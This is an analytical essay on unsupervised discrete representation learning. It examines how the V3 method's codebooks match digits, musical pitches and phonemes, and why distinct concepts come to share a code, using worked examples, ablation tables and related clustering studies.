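Captions don't always make clear which kind of matrix a figure shows. The number of rows is a good clue. If a matrix for ten digits has 40 rows, the rows must be codes, but ten rows could be codes or digits. Wu and colleagues label the vertical axis with codebook entries and draw matrices for codebooks larger than the set of labels, so labels split across several codes remain visible.

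### Does a code mean the same thing in every style?

Even the matrix of codes against labels can hide a fault, because it pools inputs of every style. Suppose that nine-tenths of the images of each digit are red and the rest are blue. Eight digits each have a clean code in both colours. The other two codes, P and Q, behave like this:

| Code | Red 8 | Red 9 | Blue 8 | Blue 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
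| P | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Q | 0 | 90 | 10 | 0 |

The network separates 8 and 9 perfectly within each ink colour, but code P means 8 in red and 9 in blue, and Q means the reverse. The pooled matrix has 90 images of 8 and 10 of 9 in row P, and the opposite in row Q. Pooled accuracy is 980 out of 1,000, or 98%, and the heatmap wrongly suggests that the network occasionally mixes up 8 and 9. Anyone who used the pooled dictionary to read phone numbers in blue ink would get every 8 and every 9 wrong, for an accuracy of 80%.

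Drawing one matrix for each colour reveals the swap. Wu and colleagues summarise such differences with σ, the standard deviation of the confusion matrices across styles. A low σ means the codes have similar meanings in every ink colour or on every instrument. Wu and colleagues don't give a formula for σ or specify how to normalise the matrices or average the deviations over the cells.

A natural reconstruction starts by dividing each style's matrix by its label totals:

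pₛ(k, y) = nₛ(k, y) / nₛ(y)

Here s is the style, and nₛ(y) is the number of inputs with that style and label. This step matters because there are nine times as many red images as blue ones, and raw counts would register that imbalance as disagreement. The next step is to take the standard deviation of each cell across the S styles and average over all K × Y cells, where Y is the number of labels:

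σ = (1 / KY) Σₖ Σ_y √[ (1/S) Σₛ (pₛ(k, y) − p̄(k, y))² ]

where p̄(k, y) is the mean of the cell over the styles. In the two-colour case, the cell for code P and digit 8 is 1 in red and 0 in blue, so its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.5. The same goes for the other three cells that involve P or Q and 8 or 9. The remaining 96 cells don't vary, so σ = 4 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.02.

That figure looks tiny for a complete swap of two digits because most cells in a good matrix are zero in every style, which lowers the average. Averaging only over the ten cells that pair each code with its own digit would give 0.1, and averaging over the twelve cells that aren't always zero would give 0.17. Dividing by S − 1 instead of S when computing the standard deviation, which is also common, would raise the original figure to 0.028. All the deviations in one version of the paper are below 0.12, so the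 choice of convention could easily change how serious they seem.

The reconstructed σ also depends on the codebook size. It is highest when each style sends a given label to a different code. With S styles and K codes, where K is at least S, this maximum is √(S − 1) / K. For eight ink colours, that is 0.26 with ten codes but only 0.07 with forty, so a deviation of 0.05 would be modest with ten codes and close to the maximum with forty. If Wu and colleagues averaged over all cells, their deviations for different codebook sizes aren't directly comparable.

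Accuracy and σ can disagree in both directions. If a codebook had twenty codes, one for each digit in red and one for each digit in blue, its majority accuracy would be 100%, but σ would be 0.05, the maximum for two colours and twenty codes. The pooled matrix would show ten split labels, but not that colour caused the splits. Conversely, a code that merged 8 and 9 equally in every colour would lower accuracy but add nothing to σ.

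Calculating σ requires both style and content labels. Wu and colleagues have style labels for their synthetic phone numbers and musical notes because they chose the ink colours and instruments themselves. Their photographs of house numbers vary continuously in font, slant, thickness and lighting, so there is no ready-made list of styles to draw separate matrices for.

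## Can a codebook learn digits and musical pitches without labels?

On clean synthetic data, a codebook can come close to learning digits and musical pitches without labels. With the V3 method, Wu and colleagues trained a ten-code codebook that reached 89.2% accuracy on digits and a twelve-code codebook that reached 99.8% on pitches. However, the arrangement of the data helps V3 a good deal. Each string of training digits is written in a single ink and already cut into separate digits, and seems to contain each digit exactly once.

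### Why separate images are not enough

Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016) used a ten-way digit code before V3, in *InfoGAN*. They trained a generative adversarial network, in which a generator makes images from random numbers and a second network is trained to tell them from real ones. They also gave the generator an input with ten equally likely values, and trained it so that another network could recover this value from the image. On the MNIST digits, matching each value to a digit gave a classifier with a 5% error rate. In one of the paper's example images, a 7 falls under the value for 9.

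Chen and colleagues write that their method "requires no supervision of any kind", but they gave the code ten equally likely values, which matches the number of digits and, roughly, their frequencies. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) reran the method with the published settings and got inconsistent digit codes. Some values of the code produced overlapping digits, and changing the continuous inputs, which were supposed to control only slant and width, often changed the digit too.

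In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) considered data generated by several independent factors. They proved that the factors can be remixed in infinitely many ways, so that each new factor depends on all the old ones, without changing the distribution of the data. A method that learns from the data alone, without labels, therefore can't tell the original factors from the remixed ones.

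The theorem is about continuous factors, but coloured digits give a simple discrete analogue. Number the eight inks from 0 to 7 and give each image the code

k = (digit + ink) mod 10

where "mod 10" means keeping only the last figure of the sum. An 8 in ink 0 gets code 8, an 8 in ink 1 gets code 9, and an 8 in ink 2 gets code 0. If all 80 combinations are equally common, every code is equally common in every ink, exactly as in a codebook of digits. A decoder that receives the code and the ink can work out the digit by subtraction, so it can reconstruct the image perfectly. Yet each code covers eight different digits in equal shares, and the majority accuracy is only 12.5%.

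Reconstruction error and code frequencies can't distinguish this scrambled codebook from a codebook of digits. Locatello and colleagues conclude that any method needs inductive biases (assumptions that favour some solutions over others) that suit the data. V3's main assumption is about how content and style vary.

### Content varies within a sample, style across samples

Someone who writes down a phone number uses many digits but usually only one pen. The next person uses the same ten digits and a different pen. Similarly, a clarinet melody has many pitches but one instrument, and an oboist can play the same pitches. Wu and colleagues generalise from such cases, where a sample is a whole phone number or recording and a fragment is one digit or note in it. Content, such as the digit or pitch, changes often between fragments, but all samples draw on the same vocabulary. Style, such as the pen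 or instrument, changes little within a sample but differs between samples.

The encoder turns each fragment separately into two vectors, one for content and one for style. Only the content vector passes through the codebook. The decoder rebuilds the fragment from the chosen code and the continuous style vector.

Having two branches doesn't by itself put digits in one and inks in the other. The digit model has a latent dimension of 512, which leaves the style vector ample room to describe the whole image, digit included. The codes would then have nothing to do. V3 therefore adds a third term to the training objective:

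L = L_rec + α L_vq + β L_V3

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the commitment loss, weighted by α = 0.01. A running average updates the codes, so there is no codebook loss. The third term, L_V3, penalises content and style vectors that vary in the wrong places.

### Four measures of variation

V3 measures how much a set of D vectors varies by their mean pairwise distance, which is the average distance between two different members of the set:

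MPD(z₁, …, z_D) = 1/(D(D − 1)) Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖

Wu and colleagues use mean pairwise distance rather than the more familiar standard deviation, arguing that it is more sensitive when vectors form several separate clusters, as the content vectors of ten different digits should. For example, if all codes are a distance of 1 apart, ten digits that use ten codes have a mean pairwise distance of 1. If five digits share one code and the other five share another, only 25 of the 45 pairs differ, and the mean pairwise distance falls to 0.56, a drop of 44%. The standard deviation (the root-mean-square distance from the centre) falls from 0.67 to 0.50, a drop of only 25%. Mean pairwise distance therefore gives the network a stronger incentive to use many codes within a string.

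V3 computes four statistics from this measure:

- C_within is the mean pairwise distance between the content vectors in a sample, averaged over samples.
- C_across is the mean pairwise distance between samples after averaging the content vectors in each sample.
- S_within is the same as C_within, but for style vectors.
- S_across is the same as C_across, but for style vectors.

Each of the two content statistics is the average of two results, one for the vectors before the network replaces them with codes and one for the vectors after. Ideally, C_across would compare how often each sample uses each code, but these counts provide no gradient for training, so it compares average content vectors instead. Two strings that use the same codes equally often have the same average, whatever the order of the digits.

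For example, the table uses two short strings, "89" in red and "98" in blue, to compare a network that puts the digit in the content branch with one that puts the ink color there. Each vector in this example is a single number, either 0 or 1.

| Statistic | Digit as content, ink as style | Ink as content, digit as style |
|---|---|---|
| C_within | 1 | 0 |
| C_across | 0 | 1 |
| S_within | 0 | 1 |
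| S_across | 1 | 0 |

### The four losses

V3 wants content to vary more within samples than across them, and style to do the opposite. It also wants content to vary more than style within a sample, and style to vary more than content across samples. Each requirement has its own loss:

- Content loss = max(0, 1 − C_within / (r · C_across))
- Style loss = max(0, 1 − S_across / (r · S_within))
- Fragment loss = max(0, 1 − C_within / (r · S_within))
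- Sample loss = max(0, 1 − S_across / (r · C_across))

L_V3 is the sum of the four losses. The threshold r is the ratio at which a requirement counts as met, and Wu and colleagues set it to 15 for digits and pitches. If C_within is 1 and C_across is 0.1, their ratio is 10 and the content loss is 1 − 10/15 = 0.33. Once the ratio reaches 15, the loss is zero and no longer affects training, which makes it a hinge loss. In the two-string example, all four losses are 0 when the digit is the content (treating division by zero as an infinite ratio) and 1 when the ink is the content.

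These losses rule out swapping digits and inks, but don't rule out the scrambled codebook. Suppose each string is in one ink and contains each of the ten digits once. Adding the ink number to each digit only changes the order of the codes, so each string still uses all ten codes once. The content vectors vary just as much within each string, their averages are still identical across strings, and the style vectors don't change. All four losses are therefore zero, even though the scrambled codebook has 12.5% accuracy.

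V3 probably avoids the scrambled codebook because it is much harder for a neural network to learn. The network would have to give a red 8 the same code as a blue 7 but a different code from a blue 8, which has the same shape. This difficulty comes from the network and the images, not from the four losses. Uneven digit frequencies would also help. If the digit 1 were more common than the others in every string, the most common code in a scrambled codebook would differ between inks, and the content loss would penalise the difference.

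### Digits, notes and cartoon characters

Wu and colleagues built three collections in which they knew both content and style, or at least content.

Wu and colleagues made PhoneNums, a collection of images of phone numbers in black, blue, green, red, teal, purple, orange and brown ink. The digits look handwritten but all come from one font, Kristen ITC, chosen partly because its digits are easy to tell apart. The researchers added small colour changes, noise and blur, and shifted the digits by up to two pixels. Each digit's shape therefore varies far less than it would between real writers.

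InsNotes contains 1,200 synthetic recordings, 100 for each of 12 instruments, including a pipe organ, a viola, a trumpet and a clarinet. Each recording has 120 one-second notes, ten for each of the 12 pitches from C4 to B4. The volume varies from note to note. The instruments were chosen because their notes decay little, so a short excerpt is enough to represent their timbre.

Sprites contains 2,160 short animations of pixel-art characters, each with a different combination of hair, body, top and bottom. The content is what the character is doing, and the style is what it looks like. The nine "actions" are three actions, each shown from three perspectives. If perspective were counted as style, there would be only three labels, and a codebook that separated all nine "actions" perfectly would be splitting each label into three codes.

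### How well do the codes match?

Wu and colleagues compare V3 with two other ways to separate content and style without labels, using nearly the same network. The first, based on mutual information neural estimation (MINE), uses an additional network to estimate how much information the content and style vectors share, and training reduces this estimate. The second uses a cycle loss. It combines the content of one input with the style of another, decodes the combination, encodes the result, and penalises any change in the two vectors.

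The table gives codebook accuracy, with the deviation across styles, σ, in brackets. It comes from an earlier version of the paper. V3 scores 99.9% and 90.1% on pitches in that version, compared with 99.8% and 90.2% in the published one.

| Data and codebook size | V3 | MINE | Cycle loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhoneNums, K = 10 | 89.2% (0.006) | 40.9% (0.081) | 71.0% (0.037) |
| InsNotes, K = 12 | 99.9% (0.001) | 13.8% (0.038) | 27.5% (0.104) |
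| InsNotes, K = 48 | 90.1% (0.045) | 23.9% (0.006) | 18.2% (0.062) |

The strongest result is on the twelve pitches, where each code stands for one pitch almost without exception, on every instrument. A network trained with pitch labels scored at most 99.9%. The MINE method scored barely above 8.3%, the accuracy of giving every input the same code.

The 89.2% accuracy on PhoneNums is close to the 90% that a codebook would score if it merged two digits and got the other eight right. The low σ is consistent with the codebook merging the same two digits in every ink. V3 reached 99.7% with 20 codes, but the cycle-loss method also improves greatly with larger codebooks, so comparing the two methods is most informative at K = 10.

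Extra codes had the opposite effect on pitches. If the published scores are majority accuracies, which don't fall when a pitch is split across several codes, some of the 48 codes must contain more than one pitch. The deviation σ also rose to 0.045. The maximum for 12 instruments and 48 codes is 0.069 under the previous section's reconstruction of σ, which suggests that instruments often use different codes for the same pitch. In that case, the larger codebook gave the network room to store timbre along with pitch. The MINE method's σ is only 0.006 at the same size because its codes are about equally uninformative on every instrument.

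V3 scored 98.5% on Sprites. The cycle-loss method made more errors but also produced a readable codebook there, so V3's advantage is smaller on these animations than on the notes.

Some of V3's lead may come from using more information. Its losses depend on which digits came from the same string, information that the MINE penalty and the cycle loss don't use, as Wu and colleagues describe them.

### Do the codes control the digit?

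A codebook could match the digits perfectly even if the decoder took the digit from the style vector and ignored the codes. Wu and colleagues have two kinds of evidence that their decoder does not do this.

The first is a retrieval test, which ranks content vectors by their distance from a chosen one and checks whether the nearest share its label. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% if all matching items come first and roughly the label's share of the data if the ranking is random. The table shows the results for the published version of V3, with ten codes for digits and twelve for pitches.

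| Label to retrieve | Using content vectors | Using style vectors | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 83.2% | 12.8% | 10.0% |
| Ink | 14.9% | 95.4% | 12.5% |
| Pitch | 89.9% | 8.9% | 8.3% |
| Instrument | 9.3% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

Distances between style vectors carry almost no information about the digit or pitch, and distances between content vectors carry almost none about the ink or instrument. Retrieval only uses overall distance, so a more flexible classifier might still find some trace of the digit in the style vectors.

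In the second test, Wu and colleagues average the style vectors of all the digits in one ink, combine the average with each of the ten codes in turn, and decode the results. Repeating this for all eight inks gives 80 images. The ten images in each ink share a style vector, so any difference in the digit must come from the code. They report that V3 reproduces the eight inks and the digits from 0 to 9 "fairly well". The other two methods get the colours about right but draw blurry shapes that resemble a 5, 6 or 8.

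This result is a little hard to reconcile with a complete merger of two digits, because the decoder could then draw at most nine different digits from the ten codes. Perhaps one of the images is ambiguous, or the model that produced them was more accurate than the 89.2% average. Either way, the test shows that changing the code changes the digit the decoder draws, while the confusion matrix can only show that the codes correlate with the digits.

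### Digits in unfamiliar inks

People can read digits in unfamiliar colours. Wu and colleagues tested whether V3's codes also carry over to new styles by making digit strings in eight new colours, including pink, gold, cyan and grey. V3 initially classified 57.8% of these digits correctly, far better than guessing but well below its accuracy on familiar colours. The content branch had therefore not learned to ignore colour in general.

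Wu and colleagues then continued training on a few examples in the new colours, using the same V3 objective and no labels. After ten examples, accuracy was 99.0%. They also report that V3 adapted better than models trained with content labels.

"Ten examples" means ten of each combination of digit and colour, or 800 digits, which is very few compared with the 800,000 in the original training set. But collecting ten of each requires knowing the digits and colours, so the adaptation set depends on some human knowledge even though the training ignores the labels. The final accuracy is higher than the 89.2% for ten codes on the original inks, so either the test used a larger codebook or the extra training separated digits that had previously shared a code.

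A harder version of this test for musical notes uses four new instruments: a grand piano, an electric piano, a flute and an Irish flute. Some of them have a sharp attack and fade quickly, unlike any instrument in the training data.

### Removing one loss at a time

Wu and colleagues also trained versions of V3 without one of the four losses, and a version that used standard deviation instead of mean pairwise distance. These are the codebook accuracies from the earlier version of the paper:

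| Training objective | Digits (K = 10) | Pitches (K = 12) |
|---|---|---|
| All four losses | 89.2% | 99.9% |
| No content loss | 58.6% | 43.6% |
| No style loss | 72.6% | 99.9% |
| No fragment loss | 100.0% | 45.5% |
| No sample loss | 65.3% | 99.7% |
| Standard deviation | 64.8% | 33.3% |

The content loss and mean pairwise distance matter on both collections. Surprisingly, removing the fragment loss gives a perfect codebook for digits but ruins the one for pitches. The published version shows the same reversal in the retrieval test. Without the fragment loss, the score rises from 83.2% to 96.3% for digits and falls from 89.9% to 26.0% for pitches.

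Wu and colleagues suggest that meeting three of the requirements can sometimes bring about the fourth. The algebra partly supports this, because the content ratio C_within / C_across times the style ratio S_across / S_within equals the fragment ratio C_within / S_within times the sample ratio S_across / C_across. If the content, style and fragment ratios are all 15, the sample ratio must be 15 too. But if the fragment ratio is 45 and the other two are still 15, the sample ratio is only 5, and the sample requirement fails.

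This explains why a loss might be unnecessary, but not why the fragment loss hurts results on digits. Wu and colleagues suspect that the best values of r and β differ between datasets. Chance differences between training runs may also contribute. Without the style loss, pitch retrieval was 89.9% in the earlier version of the paper but 72.1% in the published one. This difference makes the smaller gaps in the table hard to interpret, though the reversal for the fragment loss is much larger and appears in both versions.

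The practical problem for someone with unlabelled data is choosing the objective. The table clearly shows that the fragment loss should be removed for digits and kept for pitches, but making the table requires labels. Locatello and colleagues found the same problem on a much larger scale. They trained more than 12,000 models across six methods and seven datasets, with 50 random starting points for each setting. Random starting points and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels. Those methods learned from separate images, whereas V3 learns from strings, which might make the choice easier, but the ablation gives little reason to assume so.

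### How far does "unsupervised" hold?

V3 needs no content labels, no style labels and no pairs of examples that show the same content in different styles, so Wu and colleagues call it unsupervised. However, it uses information about which digits belong to the same string, and other researchers count that as supervision.

Bouchacourt, Tomioka and Nowozin (2017), in *Multi-Level Variational Autoencoder*, train on groups of images that share one unknown factor, such as photographs of the same person. They call this "a form of weak supervision", even though the network receives no labels identifying the person. The members of V3's strings also share a factor, but it is style rather than content. Chen and colleagues also class methods that rely on grouped data as weakly supervised, and object that such groups are generally not available.

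That objection is weaker for phone numbers and melodies, where the data already comes in groups. If each person writes a whole phone number with one pen, nobody has to sort the digits by ink. Locatello and colleagues similarly accept that it is reasonable to exploit relations between samples in sequential data such as video.

Still, the grouping decides which human concept the codes can match. If each string repeated a single digit in all eight inks, the ink would vary within strings and the digit would vary across them. The same four losses would then push ink into the codebook and digits into the style vector. V3 finds the property that changes within samples, so whoever collects the samples must make sure it is the one people care about.

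Recent theory also suggests that grouping isn't enough by itself. In *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence*, Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) study images from several domains, such as white digits on orange and green digits on black, where the only label is the domain. Matching the distribution of images in every domain doesn't guarantee that a model separates content from style, so they add assumptions, mainly that the domains differ enough and that small changes in content and style alter the image in perpendicular directions. Under these assumptions, they prove that the learned content corresponds one to one with the true content. The proof assumes continuous content, so it doesn't apply directly to a codebook of digits. Wu and colleagues support V3 with experiments, and the scrambled codebook shows that its four losses alone couldn't guarantee a match.

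V3 also needs inputs that are already cut into single symbols. Each fragment is one digit in PhoneNums and one note in InsNotes, where a short pause separates the notes. V3 therefore doesn't have to learn where one symbol ends and the next begins, which is a large part of learning an alphabet. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that V3 assumes symbols don't overlap, which excludes chords.

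All sixteen PhoneNums strings that Wu and colleagues print contain each digit exactly once, which would happen in only about one in 2,800 random ten-digit strings. This makes the content loss much easier to satisfy, because a perfect digit codebook then gives every string the same average content vector, and C_across is zero. If the digits were drawn at random, as in a more realistic phone number, some strings would have three 7s and no 2, and their averages would differ. For L independent draws, C_within is only about √L times C_across, or roughly three times for ten digits. With r = 15, even a perfect codebook would have a content loss of about 0.8, and the loss would reach zero only for strings of around 225 digits.

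V3 can still work when the fragments it trains on together don't cover the whole vocabulary. On Sprites, it trains on six fragments at a time, too few to show all nine actions, and it still scored 98.5%, with r lowered to 10. On house numbers, which often have only two digits, Wu and colleagues joined fragments from different images to cover more of the vocabulary. They recommend setting the threshold r to around 15 when content and style separate cleanly and around 5 for more complex data, so choosing r requires some idea of how clean the separation is.

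Finally, the best-known results use exactly as many codes as there are labels. Wu and colleagues point out that the true number is often unknown, so they also test codebooks two and four times as large. But a larger codebook can match the labels one to one only if the extra codes go unused, and V3 discourages this on PhoneNums and InsNotes by restarting any code that receives less than a tenth of an equal share of the fragments in a training batch. With ten codes, that threshold is 1% of the batch. This does no harm when every digit makes up 10% of the data, but a symbol that made up less than 1% would tend to lose any code it had to itself.

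## Why do distinct concepts end up sharing one code?

Distinct concepts tend to share a code when a network can reconstruct its inputs almost as well without distinguishing them. This is most likely if the concepts look alike or one of them is rare. The problem gets worse when the codes also have to capture differences in style. Wu and colleagues list it as the first limitation of their V3 method, which can give images of different digits, such as 8 and 9, the same code. A ten-code codebook still reached 89.2% accuracy on their synthetic digits, but the match is much weaker on photographs and speech.

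### House numbers and phonemes

Wu and colleagues used the photographs from Street View House Numbers (SVHN) that show at least two digits. The speech collection, Libri100, contains recordings of 331 people reading English aloud, cut into 39 phonemes. The codebooks had about twice as many codes as labels. The table gives codebook accuracy for V3 and the two competing methods from the previous section.

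| Data and codebook size | V3 | MINE | Cycle loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, K = 20 | 47.6% | 26.0% | 20.1% |
| Phonemes, K = 80 | 24.7% | 10.8% | 10.5% |

V3 is roughly twice as accurate as the other methods, but it still gets more than half of the digits and three-quarters of the phonemes wrong. If these are majority accuracies, as seems likely, splitting a label across several codes doesn't lower the score, and all the errors come from different labels sharing a code. The codebooks were large enough to give every label its own code, so their size can't explain the sharing.

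On house numbers, V3 usually learns to separate 0 and 1 first, then 2, then 3. It often confuses 5 with 6 and 1 with 7, and it usually fails to learn 8 and 9. On speech, it separates vowels from consonants quite well, but it confuses "z" with "s", which differ mainly in whether the vocal folds vibrate, and "n" with "ng", which differ mainly in where the tongue blocks the mouth.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the order depends on both how common the digits are and how similar they look. In the house numbers, 8 and 9 are both rare and similar, so we can't separate the two explanations for that pair. In the synthetic digits, every digit is equally common, but V3 still scored about what it would if it merged one pair, so mergers don't require a rare label.

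### What it costs to merge two labels

A short calculation shows how similarity, rarity and style interact. Suppose the encoder's outputs are fixed and training places the codes to minimise the average squared distance to them. Two labels make up shares p and q of the data, and their centres are a distance d apart. If they share a code, the best place for it is their weighted average, and the error rises by

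pq / (p + q) · d²

The merger frees a code, which can then split another label. Suppose that label makes up a share s of the data, and its vectors spread evenly along a line of length w, for example from upright to slanted 1s. One code in the middle of the line gives an average squared distance of w²/12, and two codes, one in the middle of each half, give w²/48. The extra code therefore reduces the average squared distance over the whole dataset by s · w²/16.

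If 1s make up 20% of the digits and w is 4, splitting them saves 0.20. The table compares this saving with the penalty for merging 8 and 9.

| Share of 8 and of 9 | Distance between them | Cost of merging | Codebook with the lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% each | 4 | 0.80 | 8 and 9 separate |
| 10% each | 1.5 | 0.11 | 8 and 9 merged, 1 split |
| 2% each | 4 | 0.16 | 8 and 9 merged, 1 split |
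| 2% each | 6 | 0.36 | 8 and 9 separate |

Merging two concepts is more likely to give the lower error when style varies more. If the slants of the 1s covered a length of 10 instead of 4, splitting the 1s would reduce the error by 1.25, and merging 8 and 9 would give the lower error in all four rows.

In V3, the encoder learns along with the codebook and other losses apply, so these numbers indicate only the direction of the pressure. Still, they show that the codebook with the lowest error can merge two labels and split a third, even when there are enough codes for all of them, so a merged code isn't necessarily a training failure.

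### Rare labels and idle codes

Rarity has a well-known effect in k-means, which places cluster centres much as a codebook places codes. *K-means clustering versus validation measures* (Xiong, Wu and Chen, 2006) examined how the true sizes of the groups affect the clustering. *Hearing Lips in Noise* (2023) credits that paper with identifying the "uniform effect", in which k-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, so the centres of small groups drift into large ones.

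*Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) gives an example with one large group and two small ones. With three clusters, k-means put part of the large group in with the small groups. With six, it gave each small group its own cluster and split the large group into four pure clusters. Extra codes can therefore separate rare labels from common ones, but only if they don't all go to the common labels. In the speech benchmark *DiscoPhon*, frequent sounds such as /a/, /i/ and silence each occur with several of the 256 units, while rare phonemes occur with only a few.

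Idle codes can force concepts to share a code. If 12 of 20 codes are idle, only eight are left for ten digits. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) notes that idle codes can be an especially severe problem in large codebooks, so adding codes may help less than expected.

Codes that are used early in training can also fall out of use later. *NSVQ* (2026) attributes this to encoder drift. The encoder's outputs keep moving during training, but only the selected codes move with them. *NSVQ* replaces idle codes while the encoder is still changing, then freezes the encoder. Wu and colleagues describe restarting idle codes only for their synthetic digits and notes, so idle codes may have contributed to the mergers on house numbers and speech.

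### Short strings and competing styles

Short strings are a particular problem for V3, which relies on content varying within a string while its average stays similar across strings. Of the house numbers with at least two digits, 57.6% have exactly two, so most strings contain at most two of the ten digits. For two digits drawn at random, a perfect codebook would make content vary only about 1.4 times as much within strings as across them. Wu and colleagues set the required ratio to 5 for this collection, so even a perfect codebook would have a content loss of about 0.7. The loss therefore keeps pushing the network to change correct codes.

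Wu and colleagues joined digits from different photographs, which eases this problem, but random strings would need about 25 digits, or a dozen two-digit house numbers, to reach a ratio of 5. Joining also mixes fonts and colours in the same string, whereas V3 relies on the assumption that style stays constant within a string. Even a single photograph can break this assumption if a shadow falls on one digit and not the next.

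V3 succeeded on the cartoon actions despite incomplete strings, so incomplete strings don't always cause failure. House numbers also differ from the synthetic digits in blur, font variety and badly fitting bounding boxes, and Wu and colleagues didn't vary these factors one at a time. Retraining on synthetic phone numbers cut to two digits would isolate the effect of length.

Speech gives clearer evidence that codes can represent something other than the label. Saloev and colleagues took the 15 phonemes that occur in both of their test sentences and compared each phoneme's distribution of Mimi codes in the two sentences. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 0.693 if they have no codes in common. The average was 0.61, compared with 0.14 after randomly reassigning the occurrences to sentences. For "s" and "g", the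 two sentences had essentially no codes in common.

Neighbouring sounds probably explain much of this difference. Each Mimi code covers 80 milliseconds, about as long as an average phoneme in these recordings, and often includes part of the next sound. Mimi's first codebook has 2,048 codes, so it can use different codes for different contexts and still keep most phonemes apart. V3 had 80 codes for 39 phonemes, or about two each. If differences in context and voice took up some of those codes, other phonemes would have to share a code.

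### Where is the distinction lost?

Concepts such as 8 and 9 can share a code either because the encoder gives them nearly the same vector or because the codebook assigns their different vectors to one code. The remedy depends on which has happened.

A linear probe, which scores each label by a weighted sum of a vector's components, can show whether the encoder captured distinctions that the codes lose, but only if it reads the vector before quantisation. After quantisation, the vector can take only K values, so a probe has to give every input with the same code the same label and can't beat majority accuracy on the same inputs.

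Judging by their notation, Wu and colleagues probed the unquantised content vector. They also probed V3's style vectors, the raw inputs, and the content vectors of a similar network trained with content labels.

| Data | V3 codebook accuracy | Probe on V3 content | Probe on V3 style | Probe on raw input | Probe on labelled network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (K = 20) | 47.6% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 21.4% | 97.0% |
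| Cartoon actions (K = 18) | 98.5% | 88.2% | 20.2% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| Phonemes (K = 80) | 24.7% | 52.1% | 40.4% | 31.8% | 78.1% |

For phonemes, the probe is right about twice as often as the codes, so the codebook loses much of the phoneme information in the encoder's output. Some phoneme information also bypasses the codebook, since the probe is more accurate on style vectors than on the raw input. The decoder can use that information whichever code it receives, which reduces the penalty for merging phonemes. The codebook is only part of the problem, though, because a probe recovers 78.1% of the phonemes from the content vectors of the network trained with labels.

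Oddly, the probe does worse than the codes on house numbers, even though the network computes the codes from the same vectors. The cartoon actions show the same gap. A flexible enough classifier could always match the codes by reproducing the nearest-code rule and then looking up the label. A linear probe can't always do this when a digit has several codes, and Wu and colleagues trained theirs for only one pass through the data. Their probe scores are therefore lower bounds on what the vectors contain, and a more flexible probe trained for longer might still find digits that the codebook loses.

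A similar encoder scores 97.0% with labels, so the photographs contain enough information and such an encoder can extract it. I therefore suspect that most of the errors on house numbers come from what the unlabelled objective teaches the encoder, rather than from the codebook.

Mandarin tone is a much clearer case of loss at the codebook. A syllable's pitch pattern, or tone, distinguishes words in Mandarin, so the same vowel can belong to different words. In *Lexical Tone is Hard to Quantize*, Osakuade and King (2026) kept the speech network and the data fixed and changed only the quantisation method. They probed both the original vectors and the vectors of the selected codes, and scored the probes with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

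| Vectors for Mandarin vowels | F1 for vowel identity | F1 for tone |
|---|---|---|
| Before quantisation | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| After k-means with 500 codes | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| After two rounds of k-means (50 + 450 codes) | 0.99 | 0.79 |

The network had encoded tone, but k-means discarded much of it while keeping the vowel. Osakuade and King think this is because tone moves the vectors much less than vowel identity does. In terms of the earlier calculation, d is small for two tones of the same vowel, so merging them adds little error. Increasing the codebook from 1,000 to 5,000 codes raised the tone score only from 0.80 to 0.87.

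The two-round method supports their explanation. It first clusters whole vowels and consonants into 50 groups, then subtracts each group's centre and clusters what remains. The subtraction removes most of the difference between speech sounds, so tone makes up more of the remaining variation. The second round therefore preserves tone better with the same total number of codes.

### Are representations or clustering to blame?

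Slabbert, Malan and Kamper (2025), in *Unsupervised Lexicon Learning from Speech Is Limited by Representations Rather Than Clustering*, studied the same question for whole words. They used recordings already cut at the true word boundaries and tested how well their systems grouped repetitions of the same word. The English test set had 8,006 different words, and they used the same number of clusters. Their main measure, purity, is calculated the same way as majority accuracy.

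The k-means system averaged the vectors across each word and reached a purity of 88.4%. Slabbert and colleagues then idealised one component at a time. When they started k-means from the correct clusters, purity fell from 100% to 81.5% as the algorithm ran. When they replaced every repetition of a word with the word's average vector plus a little noise, k-means recovered the words perfectly. A second system, which clustered sequences of discrete codes, gave similar results, with a purity of 83.6% from the correct start and 100% with ideal representations. Slabbert and colleagues conclude that the main limit is how much representations of the same word vary.

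The perfect score is weak evidence for this conclusion. If all repetitions of a word are nearly identical, almost any sensible method will group them correctly. The score therefore doesn't rule out a better method for the real, varied vectors.

The decline from a perfect start is more informative. K-means only makes changes that reduce its squared error, so its final clusters must fit the vectors better than the true words did. The human labels were therefore not even a stable solution for these vectors and this objective. This points to a mismatch between the representation and the objective, and changing either could fix it.

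Their Mandarin results are stronger evidence that the representations are to blame. With k-means clustering, purity was 63.3% for vectors from a network trained only on English and 80.5% for vectors from one trained on Mandarin. Replacing k-means with a clustering method based on a graph of similar words raised purity for the Mandarin-trained network only to 82.8%. Among the methods tested, changing the representation therefore helped far more than changing the clustering method.

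These findings are compatible with those on tone. A network can encode one property so weakly or inconsistently that no codebook will capture it, while encoding another well enough for a probe to detect it but not for k-means to separate it. For each kind of label, researchers therefore have to check why concepts share a code.

### Human labels are one partition among many

A codebook divides inputs into groups, and the human labels, treated as correct so far, are only one of many sensible ways to do that. A codebook that puts 8 and 9 together might be grouping the images by the shape of their upper half. This is an error for someone reading phone numbers, but it can't be identified as an error from the images alone.

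English speakers make a puff of air after the "p" in "pin" but not after the "p" in "spin", and they treat the two sounds as variants, or allophones, of one phoneme. *DiscoPhon* lists a single "p" for English but two for Thai, one with the puff of air and one without. A code that covers both sounds would be correct for English but would merge two phonemes in Thai, even if the sounds were identical in the two languages.

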